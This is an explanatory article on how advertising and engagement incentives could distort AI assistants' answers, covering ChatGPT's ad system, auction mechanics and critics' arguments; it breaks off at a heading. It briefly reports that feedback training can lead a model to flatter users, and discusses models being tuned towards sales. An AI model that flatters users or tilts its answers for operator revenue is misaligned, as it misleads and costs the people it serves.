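# Do advertising, engagement goals and generated interfaces distort what AI assistants show users?

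## How AI chat products earn money and what decides what they show

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude are chat products that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that run them (their operators) earn money from subscriptions, contracts with businesses and fees that software developers pay to build on the underlying models. Some also sell advertising. Microsoft has sold ads in its chat product since 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in February 2026.

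People ask assistants what to buy, where to travel and how to handle their money, so it matters whether the operator's sources of income affect the answers. There are roughly three views. OpenAI holds that a company can sell ads and keep them separate from the answers. Critics expect advertising to shape the answers eventually, whatever the company promises now. Others accept advertising if someone sets and enforces limits.

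### How an answer comes about

Every assistant uses a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece should come next. Its developer first trains it on a huge amount of text. At that stage the model can continue a document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Training on human feedback makes a language model more useful. Usually, people compare two or more replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher predicted scores. Developers also use other signals, such as users' thumbs-up ratings, automated graders and tasks with answers that a computer can check. The model learns to do whatever raises its scores,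 including things nobody meant to reward, such as flattering users if raters tend to prefer flattering replies.

Most of this work is over by the time a user types a message, but the operator still controls a good deal. The model receives the system prompt before the user's message. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which can cover anything from tone to which shops to mention, and users usually don't see it. The product may also fetch material for the model, such as web pages, entries from a shop's product catalogue, or notes saved from the user's earlier chats. The model writes its reply from all this text.

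In the last stage, display, software turns the model's output into paragraphs, links, pictures and product cards, and places other things around them, including ads. In some products, the model also composes part of the screen, building the answer from charts, forms, buttons and cards. Such an answer is called a generated interface, and the model's output determines some of its layout as well as its wording.

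### What counts as distortion

Distortion occurs when an assistant shows users something worse for them than what it would show if the operator's revenue did not depend on the choice. Suppose someone asks for a particular pair of running shoes in size 42. Two shops stock them with the same delivery time and returns policy, one at $60 and the other at $80. The more expensive shop pays the operator a commission, so the assistant recommends that shop. Without the commission, it would have recommended the cheaper one, and the user would have saved $20.

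The definition excludes ordinary mistakes, such as recommending the $80 shop because the price data are a week old. It also excludes recommending a shop that pays commission when that shop is the cheaper one, because the user loses nothing. The definition does not require intent, so a model that favours sponsors because of an accident in its training distorts its answers just as much as one that follows an instruction to favour them.

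Suppose an assistant picks the answer *a* with the highest *u(a) + λr(a)*, where *u(a)* is the answer's worth to the user, *r(a)* is the revenue it brings the operator, and *λ* is the weight on revenue. With *λ* at zero, it picks the best answer for the user, *a₀*. With a positive *λ*, it may pick another, *a₁*, but the user's loss can be no larger than *λ(r(a₁) − r(a₀))*, because otherwise the assistant would have stayed with *a₀*. So a small weight on revenue changes the choice only between answers that are nearly as good for the user. In these cases each user loses little, though the total loss over a billion users can be large, and outsiders have the most trouble proving that revenue affected the answer. Real assistants do not calculate this sum, and their answers are often not the best available to begin with, but experiments that test only glaring cases may miss this pattern.

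Jason Snyder, privacy counsel at the advertising-industry body NAI, uses the word more narrowly in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, applying it to recommendations influenced by an undisclosed financial relationship. Disclosure helps by letting a user discount the advice, but it doesn't move the cheaper shop back to the top of the list. On the counterfactual definition, a disclosed bias that leaves the user worse off is still a distortion.

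Revenue could change an answer by three routes:

- **Instructions or data given to the model.** The operator could write a system prompt that tells the model to favour a partner, or supply a product catalogue in which paying shops come first. The model may then do its honest best with slanted material.
- **The signals used to train and test the model.** If a developer rewarded replies that led to purchases or longer visits, or chose between two versions of a model by comparing what each one earned, the preference would end up in the model itself. No line of text would give it away. The developer need not have had sales in mind, either, if the replies that people rate highly also happen to be the ones that keep them chatting.
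- **The layout around or inside the answer.** A sponsored card can push the useful part of a reply off the screen, and a large "Book now" button can sit beside one option while the rest are plain text. Every word of the answer could stay the same.

The routes differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can screenshot a layout. Researchers can write their own sponsored system prompts and see how models respond, but this does not reveal what an operator's real prompt contains. Training signals are the hardest to inspect, because their effects spread through the whole model and only the developer has the records.

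The main difficulty is that researchers can't observe the answer an assistant would have given without commercial incentives. They have to approximate it, for example by running the same model with and without a sponsor in its instructions, or by comparing accounts that carry ads with accounts that do not.

### The kinds of advertising

"Ads in chatbots" covers several arrangements that have little in common apart from the payment.

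| Format | What the user meets | Example | How distortion could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ad | A labelled sponsored unit outside the answer | A carmaker's ad below an answer about self-driving cars | The ad crowds out the answer, or the user takes it for part of the advice |
| Visual ad | Sponsored pictures, video or product cards, beside the answer or among its results | A hotel's photo, price and booking button in a set of travel results | Size, position and buttons draw the user to the paid option |
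| In-answer ad | Sponsored content written into the answer or its recommendations | The assistant names a sponsor's laptop first because its instructions say to | The payment changes the recommendation itself |
| Sponsored agent | A chatbot paid for by a business, which opens after a click on an ad | A hotel chain's bot answers questions about its rooms | The user credits the seller's bot with the assistant's independence |
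| Chat data used to target ads in other products | Nothing in the chat; ads appear elsewhere | A chat about hiking leads to ads for boots on a social network | The operator gains from chats that draw out more personal detail |

ChatGPT's standard ad format is separate from the reply. Snyder reproduces a Volkswagen ad from May 2026 that appeared under a reply to a question about the best self-driving cars. It came with a "sponsored" label, a line underneath stating that ads do not influence answers, and a link to an explanation of ads and personalisation. A Hilton ad from the same month, under a reply about sights in Washington, lacked that link.

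Commissions don't fit well in the table. An operator that takes a cut of each sale made through its assistant may show nothing that looks like an ad, but it still earns more from some recommendations than from others, as in the shoe example. Snyder argues that users need to be able to see these arrangements as clearly as ordinary ads.

Matching an ad to the topic of a chat resembles what search engines have long done with queries. Snyder considers it more consequential when a company builds a lasting profile of someone's interests from what they wrote and carries that profile from one conversation or service to the next.

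### ChatGPT's advertising business

OpenAI's advertising has gone from a plan to a worldwide business in under a year. According to the trade publication PPC Land, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, halted all work on advertising in December 2025 in an internal "code red" directive. The company confirmed its advertising plans on 16 January 2026.

In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Fidji Simo set out five principles for advertising. The most directly relevant to distortion is answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Under the other four, advertising should support the company's mission by widening access to AI, and advertisers should not see conversations or be able to buy users' data. Users should control personalisation and always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI should not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT,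 and should put users' trust ahead of revenue.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) exempted the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, as well as business and education accounts. Free users could also turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. Ads were not to appear near topics such as health or politics, or in accounts whose holders OpenAI believed to be under 18. EconoTimes's *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the software that picks the ads runs separately from the system that writes the replies.

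Only large advertisers could take part at first. They had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand ad views, according to PPC Land, so the minimum bought about 3.3 million views. Within six weeks, the ad business had passed $100 million in annualised revenue and had more than 600 advertisers, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*.

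On 5 May, OpenAI introduced cost-per-click buying for ChatGPT ads, under which the advertiser pays only when somebody clicks, and opened a self-service tool for businesses of any size (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). It had recently given advertisers ways to measure what people do after a click, such as making a purchase or signing up. By the end of August, most campaigns used either cost-per-click buying or bidding optimised for such actions.

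How advertisers pay determines which user behavior benefits the operator. An operator that charges per view earns more when people ask more questions. One that charges per click earns more when they click, and advertisers who track purchases will pay most for users who go on to buy. ChatGPT's ad income therefore now depends more closely on users' decisions, which good answers are also supposed to help with. This doesn't show that OpenAI has altered any answer, but the company would gain more from breaking its promise to keep ads from influencing answers than it would have in February.

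OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that ChatGPT ads had reached an annualised revenue run rate of $1 billion, had tens of thousands of advertisers and were available in more than 40 countries. By 21 October the ads had reached 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since the launch, though not necessarily at the same time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI had also started testing sponsored agents with some US advertisers in September, according to *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Reuters-based story on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the latest figures, reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion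 after Cyber Monday, on 30 November.

These sums are run rates, not annual revenue. A company calculates a run rate by taking its revenue from a recent period, often a month, and projecting it over a full year. A run rate of $1 billion based on one month means the company earned about $83 million that month. For a growing business, the run rate is well above the revenue collected so far. If the period includes the busiest shopping day of the year, the run rate may also overstate revenue in the months to come. Reports often confuse the two measures. For example, the newsletter article *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives $20 billion as OpenAI's revenue for 2025, but the company had announced that figure as a run rate.

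By a rough calculation, ChatGPT's ads would bring in a little under $900 million in 2026 if their annualized revenue rose evenly from one published figure to the next and then held at $3 billion through December. In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads this year, according to The Daily Upside. It projects about $35 billion in revenue from all sources, so on this estimate ads would supply 2 or 3 per cent of the total.

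That share makes it hard to argue that OpenAI already depends on advertisers, but expected revenue puts pressure on a company too. WPP Media, part of one of the world's largest advertising groups, projects that ads in generative AI will be worth $100 billion a year worldwide by 2030, and Axios (2026) reports that much of the spending is likely to go to OpenAI and Google. OpenAI has also signed deals with two advertising-technology firms to find more buyers for unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

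### What the other companies do

Google and Microsoft were already earning billions from AI-powered ad placements when OpenAI confirmed its own advertising plans, according to PPC Land (2026). Google's ads appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the parts of its search engine where a Gemini model writes the reply. The separate Gemini app had no ads as of January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were no plans to add them. Microsoft began showing ads in its chatbot in 2023, when Copilot was still called Bing Chat.

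In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Amazon, which earns money from both ads and sales, added sponsored content to its shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI planned to let marketers pay to appear among the suggestions made by its assistant, Grok, which would put ads inside Grok's answers.

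Perplexity, whose product answers questions from web searches, started testing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 but was phasing out advertising by February 2026. That same month, Anthropic rejected ads in Claude and attacked the idea in Super Bowl commercials. Without advertisers, Anthropic has one less commercial reason to shape Claude's answers, but it still wants to hold on to users because it needs them to keep paying for subscriptions.

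## The case that ads can be kept apart from answers

OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT would lose much of its value if advertisers could influence its replies. But it maintains that a company can sell the space below a reply without giving advertisers that influence, much as a newspaper can sell a page to a carmaker and still print a bad review of the car. In ChatGPT, one system writes the answers and another picks the ads. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep them apart, because people who stopped trusting the answers would use ChatGPT less, leaving advertisers with a smaller audience.

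### The five principles

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, published the company's advertising principles 24 days before the first ads appeared. Some are specific enough that it would be clear if OpenAI broke them, while others mostly state an aim.

Under "mission alignment", OpenAI promises that "our pursuit of advertising is always in support of that mission", which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The link to advertising is that ads help pay for free and cheap access. It is hard to think of a profitable advertising practice that this principle would clearly forbid, since the profit could always go towards access.

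"Answer independence" is much more definite. Under it, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, states that "Answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you", and commits to keeping ads separate and clearly labelled. Developers optimise a model when they train it, so the statement about optimisation covers training as well as individual chats. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to steer people towards shopping, it would break this promise even if it kept every sponsor's name out of the model's instructions and kept the ads separate and labelled.

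"Conversation privacy" keeps chats and personal data from advertisers, but OpenAI's own advertising system processes the chats to find a suitable ad. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), when the tests began, the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views or clicks.

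Under "Choice and control", OpenAI lets users switch off personalisation and clear the data it uses for ads. It also promises to "always offer a way to not see ads in ChatGPT", including a paid tier without them. Users who switch off personalisation still get ads matched to their current conversation, but the system stops drawing on their other activity in ChatGPT.

The last principle, "long-term value", contains the promise about engagement: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A company could keep that promise and still aim for more messages, more frequent visits or more clicks. Because ChatGPT's ads appear below replies, ten quick exchanges may offer more places for an ad than one long answer that takes just as long to read. The same principle puts "user trust and user experience over revenue", which would presumably rule out pursuing those goals at users' expense. But it includes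 no measure of trust and no way for outsiders to tell when the company has put revenue first.

None of the five principles limits how many ads OpenAI may show or specifies how it should choose between advertisers. In February, the company said it would introduce more ad formats, objectives and buying models over time, but that ChatGPT's answers would always "remain independent and unbiased". OpenAI can therefore change nearly everything about its ads without breaking that promise.

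### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Asad Awan, one of the people who lead OpenAI's work on ads, defended the plan on the company's podcast on the day the tests began. According to Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Awan described an internal rubric for advertising and the technical separation between ads and answers. A fuller description of the technology came on 21 October, when the post *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance* appeared on OpenAI's *Engineering* news page. An ad stack is the set of programs that select, price and deliver ads. As EconoTimes describes it, ChatGPT's works roughly like this:

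1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. A question about sleeping bags and an ad for tents can therefore end up close together even if they share no words.
2. It searches its stock of ads for ones whose embeddings are close to the conversation's. The search is approximate, which means it may miss some of the closest matches but doesn't have to compare the chat with every ad.
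3. A language model with extra training for the job interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
4. Separate checks assess whether each candidate is eligible, whether it is relevant and how likely users are to engage with it. Other filters apply targeting and policy rules, remove duplicates, and control each campaign's budget and how fast it spends the money.
5. An auction tool decides the placement and the price. The language model that nominated the candidates has no say in either.
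6. At the last check, the system can still drop an ad because it is inappropriate or because it has arrived too late to display.
7. ChatGPT shows the winning ad below its reply, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. Someone might ask about Lisbon, then about travelling with a toddler, then whether $150 a night is realistic. The last message doesn't mention Lisbon or hotels, but the three messages together make a hotel ad an obvious match.

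Advertisers have only indirect influence over how ads are matched to conversations. They can supply "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their product might be relevant. *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for advertisers, says these hints are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee that an ad will run in any particular conversation. The system also considers the ad's text and the web page it links to. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, advertisers cannot see the queries that OpenAI's system writes to find their ads. The Information reports that advertisers can use software from two outside advertising firms, Magnite and PubMatic, to set budgets, place bids and upload ads, but that OpenAI's own system stays in control of the ads.

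The strongest technical point in OpenAI's favour is that the advertising services, models and code are separate from the ones that produce the reply. ChatGPT still answers if the ad system is slow or fails, which would be an odd design if its answers depended on the winning ad. This isn't quite proof, because engineers could build a system that used sponsors' information when it arrived in time and did without it otherwise. But such a system would need a connection from the ads back to the answers, and the design OpenAI describes has none in the ordinary course of a reply.

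The design is meant to keep *λ*, the weight on revenue in the formula *u(a) + λr(a)*, at zero when ChatGPT chooses an answer, so that revenue affects only the choice of ad. A hotel chain can outbid its rivals for the ad space under a reply about Lisbon, and the reply can still recommend another company's hotel.

### How the auction weighs money against relevance

OpenAI says that it uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The company names the type of auction but does not publish the formula, so any worked example has to assume one. A simple version multiplies each advertiser's maximum bid by a relevance score, and the highest product wins. Suppose three companies want to advertise under the same reply and pay by the click:

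| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | $3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C | $4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

B wins with the lowest bid because its ad fits the conversation best. In a second-price auction the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The runner-up, A, has a score of 2.0, and B's relevance is 0.9, so B needs a bid of 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22, to match it. B pays that amount for a click, although it was willing to pay $3.

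The price depends on A's score and B's relevance but not on B's bid, so B would still pay $2.22 if it had bid $10. When there is only one ad to sell, it therefore makes sense for advertisers to bid what a click is worth to them. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price and could lose B a click worth buying, while a higher bid could win a click that costs more than it is worth. The bids in the example are realistic, since OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

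Without the relevance weights, A would have won with its $5 bid and paid $4, the next-highest bid. The weighting earns OpenAI $1.78 less per click, but it can earn more per view, because OpenAI is paid only when someone clicks. If the relevance scores also reflect how often people click, A's ad would bring in 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 per view, in relative terms, while B's more relevant ad would bring in 2.22 × 0.9 = 2.0. Defenders of advertising have this kind of alignment in mind, and OpenAI describes its aim as maximising "both advertiser and user value".

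The alignment depends on what goes into the score. OpenAI also says that it selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and outcomes could include clicks and purchases. An ad for a miracle diet might get plenty of clicks from people who would have been better off without it, and an auction that scored ads on clicks would rank it highly. OpenAI's policy checks might catch the diet ad, but they can't do much about a well-written ad for a mediocre mattress.

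A high enough bid can still outweigh relevance. If A raised its bid to $7, its score would be 2.8, and it would take the place from B despite fitting the conversation less than half as well. It would pay 2.7 ÷ 0.4, or $6.75 a click. In February, OpenAI told users that if several advertisers were available, it would first show the ad "most relevant to your chat". Under a formula like the one above, that is no longer always true. The change doesn't affect answer independence, because both rules choose only the ad, but it shows that a detail of the system can change in advertisers' favour while the headline promise stays the same.

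### Why OpenAI might keep its promise

People won't ask an assistant which pushchair to buy if they think the manufacturer has paid for the answer. OpenAI has many users to lose. By October, ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Advertisers want to reach those people while they are deciding what to buy. A marketing manager at the electronics retailer Newegg, quoted on OpenAI's website for advertisers, wants the shop to be "part of the conversation when someone is researching what to buy". On the same website, OpenAI tells advertisers that it built its ads "with user trust in mind". If users stopped believing the answers, fewer would do their research in ChatGPT, and the ad space below the replies would be worth less.

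The argument is stronger because ads still supply little of OpenAI's income. At November's annualised rate of $3 billion, ads bring in about $2.50 a year for each weekly user. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, according to PPC Land, or $240 a year, so losing one subscriber costs OpenAI as much revenue as ads bring in from 96 average users. Plus subscribers don't see ads, but they might well leave if they learned that sponsors had influenced the model behind the answers.

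If OpenAI could raise its ad revenue by 10 per cent by tilting ChatGPT's answers towards advertisers, it would gain $300 million a year at the current rate. The company expects about $34 billion this year from everything else. Losing just under 1 per cent of that would cancel the gain, so tilting the answers looks like a bad trade on these figures.

A firm rule against adjusting answers for advertisers also makes them easier to deal with, because they have little to gain by pushing. If OpenAI made an exception for one large customer, every other large customer would have a reason to ask for one. To keep such an arrangement secret, the engineers who built it would have to stay silent, and so would any advertiser who knew what it was paying for.

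Outsiders also see trust as OpenAI's main asset, although some are less sure the company will protect it. The Next Web (2026) warned in April that if conversational ads eroded users' trust, OpenAI would have traded "its most valuable asset" for revenue it could have built up more cautiously. But it thought the early sales figures made a good outcome more likely. Sales are weak evidence of this, because advertisers would also spend more if the ads worked by confusing people.

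OpenAI's own evidence is more direct. Six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed the ads. It gave no figures and did not explain how it measured trust. Even excellent measurements would show only that people trusted ChatGPT as much as before, which would also be true if the answers got slightly worse and nobody noticed.

The main weakness of the argument from trust is that a company loses trust only when people find out about a distortion, and most users can't check the advice they get. Someone who buys a pair of shoes for $80 may never learn that another shop had them for $60. Suppose exposure would cost OpenAI 5 per cent of its income from everything except ads, or $1.7 billion. In purely financial terms, tilting answers to earn an extra $300 million would then be worth the risk if the chance of exposure in a given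 year were below about 18 per cent. The chance is probably much higher for a crude scheme, such as a list of sponsors in the system prompt, because people regularly get assistants to reveal their instructions, but it could be far lower for a small bias that came from training. So the trust argument is a good reason to expect that OpenAI won't do anything blatant, but a weaker reason to rule out small changes.

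### Where the separation stops

Running ads and answers on separate code protects the answers well against advertisers. A hotel chain that buys ads in ChatGPT cannot edit what the assistant writes about its hotels or buy a better review through the ad auction. But OpenAI runs both systems and decides what each is for, so its managers can change the answers for commercial reasons without passing any data between the two.

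Advertising could influence ChatGPT's answers through an ordinary product decision, even if no ads are fed into the model that writes them. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of that model and users rate them equally highly. One tends to end its answers by offering to compare products, which leads to more shopping questions and 5 per cent more ad revenue. If managers chose that version because of the revenue figures, they would break the promise of answer independence, at least on a plain reading. There is no evidence that OpenAI has made such a choice. Preventing it would require a rule about which figures the people in charge of the model may look at, and separating the code doesn't provide one.

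Outsiders would struggle to detect subtle adjustments that favour one product over another, since only OpenAI has the training records. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* raises this problem, drawing on the writer Alberto Romano. Ad labels don't help, because they show only which content OpenAI acknowledges as sponsored.

The privacy rules make outside checks harder too. Advertisers receive totals for views, clicks, spending and purchases, and OpenAI has no plans to report which prompts led to their ads, as Southern found. This protects users by keeping, for example, a mattress company from reading about their back pain. But it also prevents advertisers, who have the strongest financial interest in the system, from seeing which conversations their ads appeared in or whether ChatGPT treated a competitor better there.

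*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads, not whether the ads change the answers. Researchers can study that second question from the user's side by comparing accounts with and without ads, which might reveal whether the ad system affects individual replies. But if both accounts use the same model, a bias from training would appear in both sets of answers, and the comparison would miss it.

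The ads and the answering model are also connected by design in a few places. Soon after the launch, MediaPost described an "Ask ChatGPT" button in the menu attached to an ad. When a user presses it, the model can view the ad and give its opinion of the product, taking into account what it knows about the user. Simo said the feature would "reinforce neutrality", and it might, because an assistant that tells people not to buy an advertised product is hard to accuse of working for the advertiser. But the model then reads the advertiser's text before it answers, so its independence depends on how it treats the advertiser's claims.

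Outsiders can at least test this feature by asking ChatGPT about many products, both through their ads and in new chats with no ad, and comparing the answers. If the answers through the ads were consistently more favorable, that would suggest the ads influence them.

OpenAI has also taken a larger role in producing the ads. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026), the company can change advertisers' headlines, resize their images, translate their text and adjust their links to make the ads more relevant. It is also testing sponsored agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* presents as a way to make ads more useful. Neither feature changes ChatGPT's own answers. But some OpenAI staff now work to make ads more effective in the same product where others are supposed to make the advice impartial, and the same executives settle their disagreements.

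## The case that advertising will come to shape answers

OpenAI's technical separation keeps advertisers from changing ChatGPT's answers, but the company's managers can still change them. Critics expect this to happen gradually as OpenAI comes to depend on advertising revenue. They think it could happen without a secret deal with a sponsor, or even a decision to mislead anyone.

### The critics

Zoë Hitzig spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI and helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February, the day ChatGPT's first ads appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit* reprints her essay for the New York Times. Hitzig does not consider ads immoral, since AI is expensive to run and ads can pay for wider access. She expected the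 first ads to follow OpenAI's published principles, but she worries about later versions because she thinks a growing ad business will give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules".

Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. In its early years, the company promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blames gradual pressure from an advertising business that rewarded engagement. Facebook's history is good evidence that a company can drop a founding promise once ads fund it. It is weaker evidence that ads will shape an assistant's answers, because the broken promises concerned privacy and voting, and Facebook never offered its users impartial advice.

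Hitzig thinks ChatGPT's users have more at stake because they have told it about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no agenda. She would accept advertising if a board had binding power over how this data is used. Alternatively, she would make businesses that use AI pay a surcharge to subsidise access for everyone else, or hand the data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to the users.

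*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay by a security expert and a data scientist on security writer Bruce Schneier's website, is more concerned with persuasion. Someone planning a holiday can't tell whether an assistant suggested a hotel chain because it suits them or because the chain pays for every mention. An assistant can also respond to each doubt the person raises, which a printed ad can't do. The essay cites a review of 121 randomised trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour, and a later review of eight studies that found no significant difference between them. So an assistant could probably sell things well if its operator wanted it to, though the trials don't show whether operators will want that.

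The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects advertisers to press for more than a labelled box, because ChatGPT's main attraction is its personal conversations. It sees ads in ChatGPT as part of what the writer Cory Doctorow calls "enshittification", in which a platform attracts users with a good service, then turns to its business customers, then squeezes its users for more money. The centre wants regulators to require independent audits and a separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who work on the model's behaviour.

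### Mock-ups of sponsored answers

OpenAI has at least discussed putting sponsored content into ChatGPT's answers. In December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's models could "prioritize sponsored content to ensure it shows up in ChatGPT responses", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads May Prioritize Sponsored Content In AI Responses* (2025). Someone asking for a mascara might see one sponsored by the beauty chain Sephora.

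Employees had also made mock-ups of less intrusive formats. One put sponsored information in a sidebar, and staff discussed a notice that the results included sponsored ones. Another showed ads only after the user expressed more interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses* gives the example of someone who asks about a trip to Barcelona, clicks on the Sagrada Família and then sees sponsored links to tours.

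OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that the company was "exploring what ads in our product could look like" and said any approach would respect people's trust in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Said to Explore Advertising in ChatGPT as Monetization Pressures Mount* (Sun, 2025) reports that OpenAI also said it would not alter ChatGPT's main model for advertising and would build separate systems to find relevant ads. This matches the design OpenAI described in October 2026.

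About three weeks after the report, OpenAI publicly promised that ads would not influence answers. The mock-up story gives both sides some support, because people inside the company thought sponsored answers were worth discussing and the company then ruled them out. But its position on advertising had already changed considerably. Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, and ChatGPT had ads less than two years later.

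### The pressure to earn more

In early 2025, OpenAI projected internally that its revenue from each non-paying user would be $2 a year in 2026 and $15 by the end of the decade, Sun reports. That would bring in about $110 billion in total through 2030. ChatGPT's ads now earn roughly $2.50 a year per weekly user, which is above the 2026 target but would have to grow about sixfold to reach the later one. Some of that increase could come from other sources, such as commissions on sales.

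Investors also expect OpenAI to grow, which is why they pay so much for it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, around 24 times the revenue it expects this year.

OpenAI could earn more from each user by showing more ads or charging more for them, and neither requires any change to the answers. It could also try to have more conversations that advertisers will pay to appear in. As of June 2025, only 2.1 per cent of ChatGPT queries were about products people could buy. If someone asks why their bedroom is cold, a reply that ends by offering to compare heaters creates a place for an ad that a reply about draughts doesn't. Because the offer might well be useful, it would be hard to object to.

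Google faces similar pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, reports that four sponsored placements appeared in a single AI Mode answer for retail shoppers in November 2026, two weeks after Google said that AI Mode earned less. The timing doesn't prove that disappointing revenue led to the format, since Google had probably been working on it for longer than two weeks. The placements do show that Google is now willing to put four ads in one AI answer.

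### How answers could change without an order

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* describes the mechanism critics have in mind. Once a product carries ads, advertising incentives tend to spread as they become part of revenue targets and product development, and they start to blur boundaries that used to be clear.

Large internet companies usually test a change on some users before giving it to everyone. Suppose an operator adopts any change that raises ad revenue by 2 per cent, unless the test detects a fall in users' ratings. If the tests can't detect a fall smaller than 0.5 per cent, a change that lowers ratings by 0.3 per cent passes undetected. After 20 such changes, revenue is up by 49 per cent and ratings are down by nearly 6 per cent.

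Everyone in this example followed the rules. The operator could discover the problem by leaving a small group of users on the original version and comparing them with the rest after a year. But fixing it would mean giving up a third of the ad revenue, which the company has probably already included in its budget.

The formula *u + λr*, value to the user plus weighted revenue, shows which answers would change first. The option with the highest total wins:

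| Option | *u* | *r* | Total at *λ* = 0.2 | Total at *λ* = 1 | Total at *λ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsponsored | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sponsored, nearly as good | 9.5 | 1 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Sponsored, clearly worse | 7 | 1 | 7.2 | 8 | 11 |

The nearly-as-good option beats the unsponsored one when *λ* exceeds 0.5, because 9.5 + *λ* is then more than 10. The clearly worse option wins only when *λ* exceeds 3. In general, the choice flips when *λ* is greater than the user's loss divided by the operator's extra revenue. As *λ* rises, choices between nearly equal options therefore change first, and the company can truthfully answer any complaint by saying that the sponsored product is a good choice.

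Suppose an assistant answers many questions, each with one sponsored option that brings in 1 unit of revenue when picked. The sponsored option is worse than the best alternative by 0 to 10 points, with every gap equally likely. At *λ* = 0.5, the assistant picks the sponsored option 5 per cent of the time, and the affected users lose 0.25 points on average. At *λ* = 1, it picks it 10 per cent of the time, and they lose 0.5 points on average. Doubling *λ* therefore doubles the revenue but quadruples the total loss to users. The first increases in *λ* seem to do little harm to a manager who compares revenue with quality, but each further increase of the same size adds a larger loss for the same extra revenue.

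Outsiders would struggle to notice the early steps. At *λ* = 0.5, the average loss over all questions is only 0.0125 points. If ratings of answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, researchers would need around 400,000 rated answers with the bias and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they knew which questions were affected, they would need only about 1,000 of each. An operator with a billion users could easily collect either number, and would also know which questions were affected.

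The value of *λ* summarises how far a company's decisions favour revenue, so a series of small product changes can raise it without anyone intending to. The model doesn't show that this has happened at OpenAI or anywhere else.

### Why Anthropic and Perplexity turned ads down

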